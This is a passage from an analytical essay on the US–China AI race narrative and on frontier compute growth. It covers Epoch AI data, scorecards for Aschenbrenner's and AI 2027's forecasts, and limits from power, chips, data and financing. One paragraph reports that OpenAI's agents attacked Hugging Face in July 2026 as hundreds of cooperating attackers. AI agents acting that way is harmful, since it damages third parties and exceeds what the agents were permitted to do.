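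This precedent shows how fear of a rival can persuade a government to fund an uncertain technology, and how hard it is to combine many separate efforts. But it is a poor guide to whether AGI is possible now. A single H100 is roughly 100,000 times as fast as the machine that the programme's planners hoped would be enough. The planners also had no scaling laws with which to predict whether more computing power would help. Their annual budget, adjusted for inflation, was several hundred times smaller than that of the project Berg and Ho describe.

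### How race talk is used

Anyone who argues that the race is largely imaginary has to explain why so many people believe in it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes that the narrative of a race to superintelligence with China is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of a race with China took hold. American worries began in 2017, when China's government announced its aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as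 the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

The story of an AI race has supported very different policies. Under President Biden, it helped justify tight controls on chip exports, while companies have used it to argue against rules for themselves. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses connected unrestricted AI development with American values and that senators then repeated the connection.

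*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, places less responsibility on companies than on officials and policy commentators who see AI as a key to national security. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how promises about an undefined future keep attracting money because nobody can check them. This description fits vague talk of transforming civilisation better than Aschenbrenner's predictions, which include dates.

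The evidence about the motives of those who spread the story of a race is fairly strong, but it doesn't show whether the story is true. Transformer's account also isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because it draws on a paper he co-wrote. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a more useful claim, that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If that is right, domestic regulation could do a lot to slow it, but so could merging the companies, which is awkward for people who think a national project is unnecessary.

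Critics also worry that talking about a race will start one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays by a group of British experts who think this risk matters more than whether the talk is accurate. Kannegieter compares such talk to the fear that one country after another would fall to communism, which helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War.

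The effect of American race talk on China is hard to measure. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). American export controls had given him an obvious reason to want Chinese chips. China had also set its 2030 AI target before most of the race talk began, so the talk can't fully explain China's push.

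### Rapid progress and real rivalry

Some sceptics' case depends on AI remaining weak, and the last two years have undermined it. In 2024 Kannegieter argued that language models couldn't reason, citing a test of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 97.5% on the test's original version.

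This counts less against Ding's theory and *AI as Normal Technology*, because they predict slow adoption, which is compatible with excellent models. The drawback is that good test results can never count against them. A large rise in productivity across the economy within a few years would count against them, and so would a developer whose automated research kept widening its lead.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, blames the belief in a race. He argues that OpenAI took a technology that millions of programmers use with few problems, and recklessly added dangerous features and removed restrictions. He says people who think humanity's fate depends on winning care less about the damage they do along the way. This may explain OpenAI's carelessness, but if changes like these can turn an everyday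 tool into hundreds of cooperating attackers, the technology is dangerous whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

Others have responded to the events of 2026 without playing down AI. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with the many threats that advanced AI could pose, and Tooze calls for thinking about AI as something radically new. Critics of the race no longer all expect little from the technology, if they ever did.

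One objection is that a race is real if governments behave as though it is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both spoke of beating China. Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, argues that each side has to assume the other might cheat, so both may find it safer to keep going. Sceptics can accept this and still deny that there is a prize, because two countries can spend enormous sums and take serious risks to reach a goal that gives neither of them lasting control.

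Kluth thinks the contest may be less like a prisoner's dilemma than like chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The difference matters because racing is not always the better choice in chicken. A driver who is sure that the other won't swerve should swerve, since losing is better than crashing. A supporter of racing would have to argue that coming second is as bad as crashing, and whether that is true depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be.

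## How fast frontier compute has grown, and how earlier forecasts fared

All four camps start from the growth of compute, which can at least be measured. But "compute growth" can refer to the size of a single training run, the capacity of the largest data centre, the chips sold worldwide or the electricity they need. These have grown at different rates, from about two to about five times a year. Over four years, the lowest rate gives a factor of about 16 and the highest about 625, so using the wrong rate can cause an error of more than an order of magnitude.

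| What is measured | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 2010–2024 | 4–5 times | 5–6 months |
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | August 2024 – June 2026 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest site | mid-2024 – September 2026 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
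| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2024 – October 2026 | 2.5 times | 9 months |

Nearly all of these figures come from Epoch AI or people who work with it, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Training runs

The best-known estimate of compute growth is 4 to 5 times a year, which Epoch AI researchers published in 2024. Pilz and colleagues give 4.1 times a year for the most notable models since 2010. More recently, Epoch AI put growth for frontier language models since 2020 at about 5 times a year, with a 90% range of 4 to 6.

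The leading AI supercomputers grew more slowly than training runs, becoming 2.5 times faster each year between 2019 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest of the growth in training runs, a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2 a year, must have come from longer runs, better utilisation, or developers giving one run a larger share of their chips. These gains can't continue for long, because even 1.6 times a year compounds to a factor of ten in five years, and no developer wants to extend a three-month run to thirty months. Unless developers link several sites together, growth in training compute should eventually slow towards the rate for individual supercomputers.

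### Estimating undisclosed compute

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from what they do disclose. It estimated 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. For Mistral Large, it divided the known training cost by a cloud company's prices. Anthropic's comments suggested only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", so the estimate runs from 1.1e25 to 1e26 FLOP, almost a factor of ten.

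When Epoch AI has no such evidence, it estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that would match the model's score on each test and takes the median. To allow for better methods, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

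The method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1e24.

The method also becomes less useful as the field advances. Better algorithms raise scores without more compute, so the method overestimates the training compute of newer models. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer, and most frontier models since 2025 are reasoning models.

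Different analysts can also reach very different totals for the same model. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 6.4e25 FLOP. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* assumes about 100,000 H100s and puts the total at "possibly" 3e26 FLOP, nearly five times as much. The first figure is three times the compute of GPT-4, and the second is about fourteen times.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less

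OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The following month, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was the better model.

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the phase that the scaling laws describe, the model learns to predict the next token. In post-training, developers adjust the pretrained model, since 2024 increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI relied mainly on more pretraining to improve GPT-4.5, but its first reasoning models had already shown that extra post-training could raise mathematics and programming scores more cheaply.

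Post-training had been a small part of total training compute, so OpenAI could multiply it several times and still save compute by starting from a smaller pretrained model. In a hypothetical example, one model uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 5 for post-training, while another uses 30 for each. The second gets six times as much post-training but uses 60 units in total instead of 105. A smaller model also needs less compute for each practice attempt, and costs less to run once it has hundreds of millions of users.

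OpenAI could make this saving only once, because when post-training has grown as large as pretraining, multiplying it again greatly increases total training compute. AI 2027 estimated that pretraining still took 60% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024 and expected the proportions to reverse by 2026.

GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that compute growth had stalled. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled that year, but the company put less of it into this one model.

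### The largest known run

In September 2025, the largest published estimate of any model's training compute was about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. A much larger run would have been hard at the time, because xAI's 200,000 chips at Colossus in early 2025 would take 72 days to perform 5e26 operations at 40% utilisation, and no other site was bigger until that summer. xAI is unusually open about its hardware, so its runs are easier to estimate than its rivals'.

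In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. This probably reflects secrecy more than a halt in growth. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or the other leading closed models of 2026.

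The size of the largest data centre gives a rough upper limit on the compute of a single training run. In May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Running it for a hundred days at 40% utilisation would provide 2.6e27 FLOP, about five times the compute used to train Grok 4. Growth of five times a year from Grok 4's release would have required a run of about 2.5e27 FLOP by July 2026. The old trend could therefore have continued only if a developer had used the entire largest site for one run or linked several sites.

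Training compute has grown only about 2.6 times a year since GPT-4 came out if no training run has exceeded 5e26 FLOP, but more than four times a year if one reached the upper limit by July. Outsiders can't currently tell which is closer to the truth.

### The largest sites

Data centres are much easier to observe. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from satellite images, building permits and company statements, then converts it into computing capacity using the efficiency of the chips the owner probably installed. For the record-holding sites, it expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 on capacity and three months on the date about 80% of the time.

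| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |

The seven-month doubling time is based on ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data at random within their likely errors, the growth rate mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The supercomputers' growth rate of 2.5 times a year is within that range, so the newer figure doesn't show that building has sped up.

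In June, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, another xAI site, would take the record in July with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It expected no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. Growth would then return to roughly the old trend once buildings in Iowa and Louisiana open with more than three million H100-equivalents each. Anyone looking only at the record in mid-2027 may therefore mistake a gap between construction projects for a slowdown.

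The largest site also isn't necessarily the largest training cluster. Its owner may divide it among several jobs or customers. A developer can link separate campuses for one run, though Epoch AI says this is still uncommon and nobody has demonstrated it at the largest scale.

Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a running summary of its research. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, against 3.3 times for computing, which implies that computing per watt rose about 43% a year. This fits the roughly 40% annual gain in chip efficiency reported in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The two site trends are therefore consistent, although Epoch AI derives much of the computing series from power.

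### Chips sold worldwide

Epoch AI used to say that the world's total AI computing capacity was growing 3.3 times a year. On 29 October 2026 it reported that new capacity was growing about 2.5 times a year. The first figure seems to describe growth in all the chips in existence, and the second growth in the chips added each quarter.

The older and newer findings use the same measure but cover different periods. Despite its wording, the older finding came from a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. That trend starts in 2022 and so includes the rush to buy H100s after ChatGPT. Epoch AI found that additions grew about sixfold in 2023 because of that rush. The newer trend starts in 2024. Growth has therefore slowed since the rush, but the fall from 3.3 to 2.5 didn't happen in the last few months.

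There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI considers them statistically insignificant. They might only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, because the company had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

The total stock of computing power can grow faster than annual sales for a while. If sales in three successive years are 10, 25 and 62, they grow 2.5 times a year, but the total goes from 10 to 35 to 97, growing 3.5 times and then 2.8 times. Epoch AI estimates that this happened in 2025, when the world's stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7 times. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Nvidia's installed computing power grew 2.3 times a year from 2019. The latest one-year figure for worldwide compute capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed in November 2026, is 2.6 times.

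These totals are estimates too. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's sales from the company's revenue and chip prices. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, though at this pace of growth old chips hardly affect the total. The delay between sale and use matters more. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running by then if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six.

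The total power needed by AI chips is known only roughly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the chips then counted needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

### Scoring Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner's most eye-catching forecast, made almost two and a half years ago, was a one-gigawatt cluster in about 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If Colossus 2 also has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected, it uses about 0.86 kilowatts for each, not far below the one kilowatt that Aschenbrenner assumed.

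But Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2, and the programming company Cursor also uses it. Aschenbrenner was forecasting the size of training clusters, and a site with several tenants probably isn't one.

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of about 100,000 H100-equivalents by about 2024 | Colossus 1 reached this in September 2024 | Correct |
| The largest clusters grow tenfold every two years | The largest site grew at a rate of elevenfold every two years | On track |
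| A cluster of about 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW by about 2026 | Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million (projected) and 946 MW | On track as a site, unmeasurable as a training cluster |
| AI investment of $500 billion in about 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2027 | Approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 | Ahead |
| Tens of millions of H100-equivalents shipped in about 2026 | About 13 million in 2025; growth of 2.5 times would give 33 million in 2026 | On track |
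| World AI power equal to 5% of US electricity production, about 25 GW, by about 2026 | Over 10 GW in January 2026 | Too roughly measured to score |
| $100 billion a year in AI revenue at one company by mid-2026, if revenue kept doubling every six months | Anthropic reportedly at a rate of $65 billion in July | Behind |
| Training compute grows a little over threefold a year to 2027 | 4–5 times a year until 2024, few public estimates after early 2025 | Ahead at first, now unmeasurable |

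His investment forecast is the most impressive, because $1 trillion a year sounded extravagant in 2024. Epoch AI expected total worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach that rate in 2026, a year earlier than he forecast. It put US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or about $450 billion a year.

The revenue line was more a conditional projection than a forecast, and companies report AI revenue in different ways. The Anthropic figure comes from an unnamed source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Revenue was projected to double every six months, so a shortfall of about a third amounts to a delay of a few months.

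Dubach (2026) reaches a similar verdict in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finding substantial support for the forecasts about technology and infrastructure and much less for those about politics. He also notes that someone who read chip-industry analysis and company presentations in 2024 could have worked out most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts. In his view, Aschenbrenner's new contribution was to commit to a timeline in which all the trends compounded. The table fits this description, since most of it extends trends that were already visible. It supports Aschenbrenner's forecasts of construction and spending but hardly tests his claims about superintelligence or war.

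Dubach also credits him with seeing early that models would gain much from more time to think before answering. Those gains have since weakened the link between the size of a cluster and the size of a training run, as GPT-5 showed.

### Scoring AI 2027

AI 2027's central forecast, made in April 2025, was that the leading AI company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year through the end of 2027. This combines 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's stock of computing power with 1.5-fold annual growth in the company's share of it.

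OpenAI is the best test because it has disclosed its data-centre power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into computing capacity by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year were roughly the same mix as Nvidia sold. This gives about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, or roughly fourfold growth each year. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported spending and plausible rental prices gives a similar total. Neither estimate includes the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add a quarter to the total.

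| AI 2027's forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company's compute grows 3.4 times a year | OpenAI's grew about 4 times in both 2024 and 2025 | Ahead |
| The leading company has 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027 | OpenAI had 10–15% at the end of 2025 | On track |
| A world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, growing 2.25 times a year | About 20 million sold; later growth of 2.6 times in a year | Slightly ahead |
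| The leading company spends $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026 | OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion, then planned $50 billion | Correct, then ahead |
| World spending on AI data centres of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027 | Approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 | Ahead |
| The leading company uses about 10 GW by December 2027 | 1.9 GW at the end of 2025; OpenAI expected "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 | On track, if OpenAI's own forecast is right |
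| A training run of 1e27 FLOP by May 2025 | The largest known run was 5e26, for a model released in July 2025 | Behind |
| Runs of 4e27 FLOP by February 2026 and 2e28 by March 2027 | No public estimates | Unmeasurable |

AI 2027's forecast of OpenAI's 2025 spending matched exactly partly by luck, since another of its tables has $12.5 billion for that year and $30 billion for 2026. Its forecast of the world's stock was close even though it started from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply fewer than seven million. The stock then grew faster in 2025 than forecast, which more than made up the difference.

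In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company's spending would grow only 2.4-fold a year. Since a dollar also buys more computing each year, both companies should stay ahead of the 3.4 line if their spending keeps growing this fast.

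AI 2027's forecast did worst on the size of individual training runs. It assumed that the leading company would put 40% of its compute into training runs until 2027. Epoch AI's spending estimates imply that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took only about 7% of the company's compute in 2024. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because AI 2027's also includes failed attempts and unreleased models. But if a company uses most of its compute for experiments and serving customers, its stock of chips can grow faster than forecast while its largest training run is much smaller than forecast.

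## What could stop compute growing several more orders of magnitude

The largest known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5e26 FLOP. In a 2024 study of how far training could grow, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times as much compute, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. How long it takes depends on the growth rate, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) offers three candidates:

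| Growth a year | What has grown at this rate | Time to grow 400-fold | Date, counting from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Frontier training runs since 2020 | 3.7 years | Spring 2029 |
| 2.5 times | Computing power of the chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 6.5 years | Early 2032 |
| 1.49 times | Computing power that a dollar buys since 2023 | 15 years | 2040 |

The last row shows what would happen if spending stopped growing and only the chips improved. The dates would be somewhat earlier if a developer has already completed a larger run in secret. After a run five times the size of Grok 4's, about the most that the largest site could have managed by mid-2026, compute would still have to grow 80-fold, which would take until spring 2031 at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year.

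The 2024 study considered four physical constraints separately. For each, it estimated the supply in 2030, assumed that one developer could get 10–40% of the power or chips, and worked out the largest training run possible in two to nine months.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
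| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Signal delays | – | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. It didn't try to settle whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, which now looks like the harder question.

### Power

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030 and training runs to last three times as long. It also expected a switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers that chips process twice as fast, to double efficiency again. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

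A single campus probably couldn't supply that. All the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, had about 5 gigawatts between them. The study expected American data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with ordinary computing taking 60. If the largest AI company got a third of the remaining 30 and used 80% of its share for one run across linked sites, it would have 8 gigawatts for that run.

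This now looks too cautious. The study's central estimate was that the largest company would have 10 gigawatts in 2030, but OpenAI expects to have at least that much in 2027. Individual sites have kept growing too. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had reached an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

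Grid expansion is harder to speed up. New transmission lines in the United States take about ten years. When the study came out, the wait to connect a power plant had reached five years, and transformers could take two years to arrive. A developer can avoid much of this delay by generating power on site, but gas plants need pipelines, which the head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, named as a possible obstacle. Cost is less of a problem, because the study estimated that powering the chips would cost only about 40% as much as the chips themselves, even in 2030.

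*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion in October 2026 because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. A 3% cut is far from a halt, but it shows that even a customer with plenty of money can't always get data-centre capacity on time.

### Chips and memory

After printing an AI chip's circuits, TSMC mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, on a thin layer of silicon that carries signals between them. The 2024 study projected that this packaging step and the memory would limit production, and that the number of chips would grow 30–100% a year.

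Packaging capacity has grown at the top of that range or faster. TSMC could package roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates collected by Epoch AI. Capacity therefore grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and nearly doubled in 2025.

Further growth will depend on new factories more than past growth did. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the most advanced processors. They can still get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but there are few other buyers left to outbid for packaging and memory.

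Memory now seems to be a tighter constraint than packaging, which Epoch AI identified as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI's cost breakdown found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Part of this shift may just reflect newer chips carrying more memory. But memory makers had expanded partly by converting production of ordinary computer memory to make memory for AI chips, which raises output quickly but can't go on indefinitely.

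Even so, the 2e29 run could finish in 2029 if developers lengthen their runs and give one run a larger share of the world's chips. The 2032 date in the first table assumes they do neither. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, companies will have bought about 340 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. A run of 2e29 FLOP lasting just under nine months, at 40% utilisation, needs about 22 million of them, which is under 7% of the total. With 8-bit arithmetic, it needs half as many. So the physical supply of chips doesn't rule out the fast rate for the next few years, provided that somebody pays for the chips a run needs and uses them all for that run.

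### Data and signal delays

Under the usual scaling laws, training the best model for a given amount of compute means increasing model size and data together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets had 15 trillion when Epoch AI did its study. Epoch estimated that the whole indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a run of 8e28 FLOP.

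To get further, the study added images and video, which might each contribute about as much as text, and allowed for developers reusing the same data several times. *Slowdown After 2028* argues, more pessimistically, that the web is already repetitive. A model learning to work out what a building is for would learn the same thing from each of 10,000 descriptions of churches, however varied they look. If so, training on the data again would add very little.

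Developers can also use models to write new training data. Epoch AI calculated that a model reasoning step by step could write text good enough to train a successor ten times its size, and that producing the text would take about as much compute as the training. That would double the compute needed, but it wouldn't stop growth. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and the shift to reinforcement learning since 2024 has moved much of training into those fields. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to change how developers use compute than to stop them using more of it.

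Signal delays are the most distant limit. A model processes its data in batches, and each batch has to pass through every layer of the model and back before the next can start. Adding chips speeds this up only to a point, because signals take time to travel between them. Epoch AI estimated that a very large cluster would need at least about 400 microseconds per layer. A hypothetical model with 1,000 layers would then need 0.4 seconds per batch and could process about 58 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, the size rumoured for GPT-4, that is 3.5 quadrillion tokens, over four times what the 2e29 run needs.

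### How long a run can last

The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a developer who starts a long run has to finish it with the methods and chips available when it began.

The best length follows from a short calculation. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute achieves each year, and that chips improve 1.35-fold for the same money. Waiting a year to start therefore makes each day of training about 4.05 times as productive. If the model has to be ready on a fixed date, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to

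L × 4.05^(−L)

which is highest when L = 1 / ln 4.05, or about 0.715 years. That is 8.6 months. A run of a full year achieves slightly less than one of six months, despite using twice the chip time.

If the trend continues, frontier training runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, compute growth would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. At 3.6-fold, the 400-fold increase would take 4.7 years instead of 3.7. The limit also depends on the speed of progress. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the best length for a training run would be a year, and if AI systems greatly accelerated AI research, it would be shorter than 8.6 months.

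### Longer lead times

Bigger projects take longer to complete, which slows growth in a different way. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each scale of investment:

| Compute investment | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
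| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Get a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Get a new leading-edge chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time it takes to build. The delays add up because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase would earn. Rather than fund it all at once, which would let everyone start building immediately, investors prefer to pay for ten times as much compute, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next step. Longer builds therefore postpone each later decision. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend at the time would have produced.

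Later events count against the strong version of this argument. It was based on OpenAI's compute spending growing 2.2-fold a year, but that spending has since grown about threefold a year. The same analysis dated Hyperion to late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects most or all of it about two years earlier. Investors also haven't always waited for results. Lead times probably still matter at the top of the table, because no developer has yet needed a new leading-edge factory built for it alone, though governments might shorten some of them.

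### The developers' share of the world's chips

Developers have been able to increase their compute faster than chip production has grown because they started with a small share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta's frontier laboratories used perhaps another 15%. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and uses such as recommending videos.

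Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's stock of compute, and quadruple theirs every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's stock instead grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI reported for the latest year, they would have all of it by late 2029. In practice they can't get that far, because Google, Meta and others want chips too. Before the end of the decade, the leading developers' compute will probably have to grow at about the same rate as the world's stock.

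Training runs could grow a little more than this suggests. The final runs of released models took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so a developer could make its largest run four times bigger by giving it 28%. It could do this only once, and the extra compute would have to come from experiments or from serving customers.

Once the room is used up, continued fourfold annual growth in developers' compute would require worldwide spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect compute growth to stop, since constant spending would still add better chips every year. *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar view by a different argument. It expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress that took about six years would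 take 20 to 25.

### Who pays

The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had capital expenditure of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. According to Fitzgerald, the cash they had left over after investment fell 70%, from $209 billion to $62 billion over twelve months. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter.

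The four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027 and end up $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

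None of this has stopped the spending yet. The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies to over $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. With each dollar buying 49% more computing, that increase gives about 2.4 times as much compute, so even this optimistic forecast implies only the slow rate of growth.

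The strongest evidence that developers can borrow what they need comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). It traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Most of this was borrowed not by Anthropic but by separate companies, which used it to buy chips and build data centres and will repay it from the rent. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt, and Google gave similar support for the buildings. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the chip debt that Broadcom backed but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it didn't back, partly because the backed debt also gets repaid first.

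Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term, which seems right for sums of this size. But the method works because a large, profitable company backs a young one, so it becomes less reassuring as the large companies run short of cash. The chips and buildings also have to be paid for whether or not customers stay. Kahn (2026) describes this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

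### The revenue needed for another tenfold rise

Anthropic's prospectus lets us estimate what the next order of magnitude in compute would require. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that this was enough for its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion.

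By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of recent findings. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, spending ten times as much, or $400 billion a year, would require annual revenue of about $830 billion, roughly twelve times Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $67 billion.

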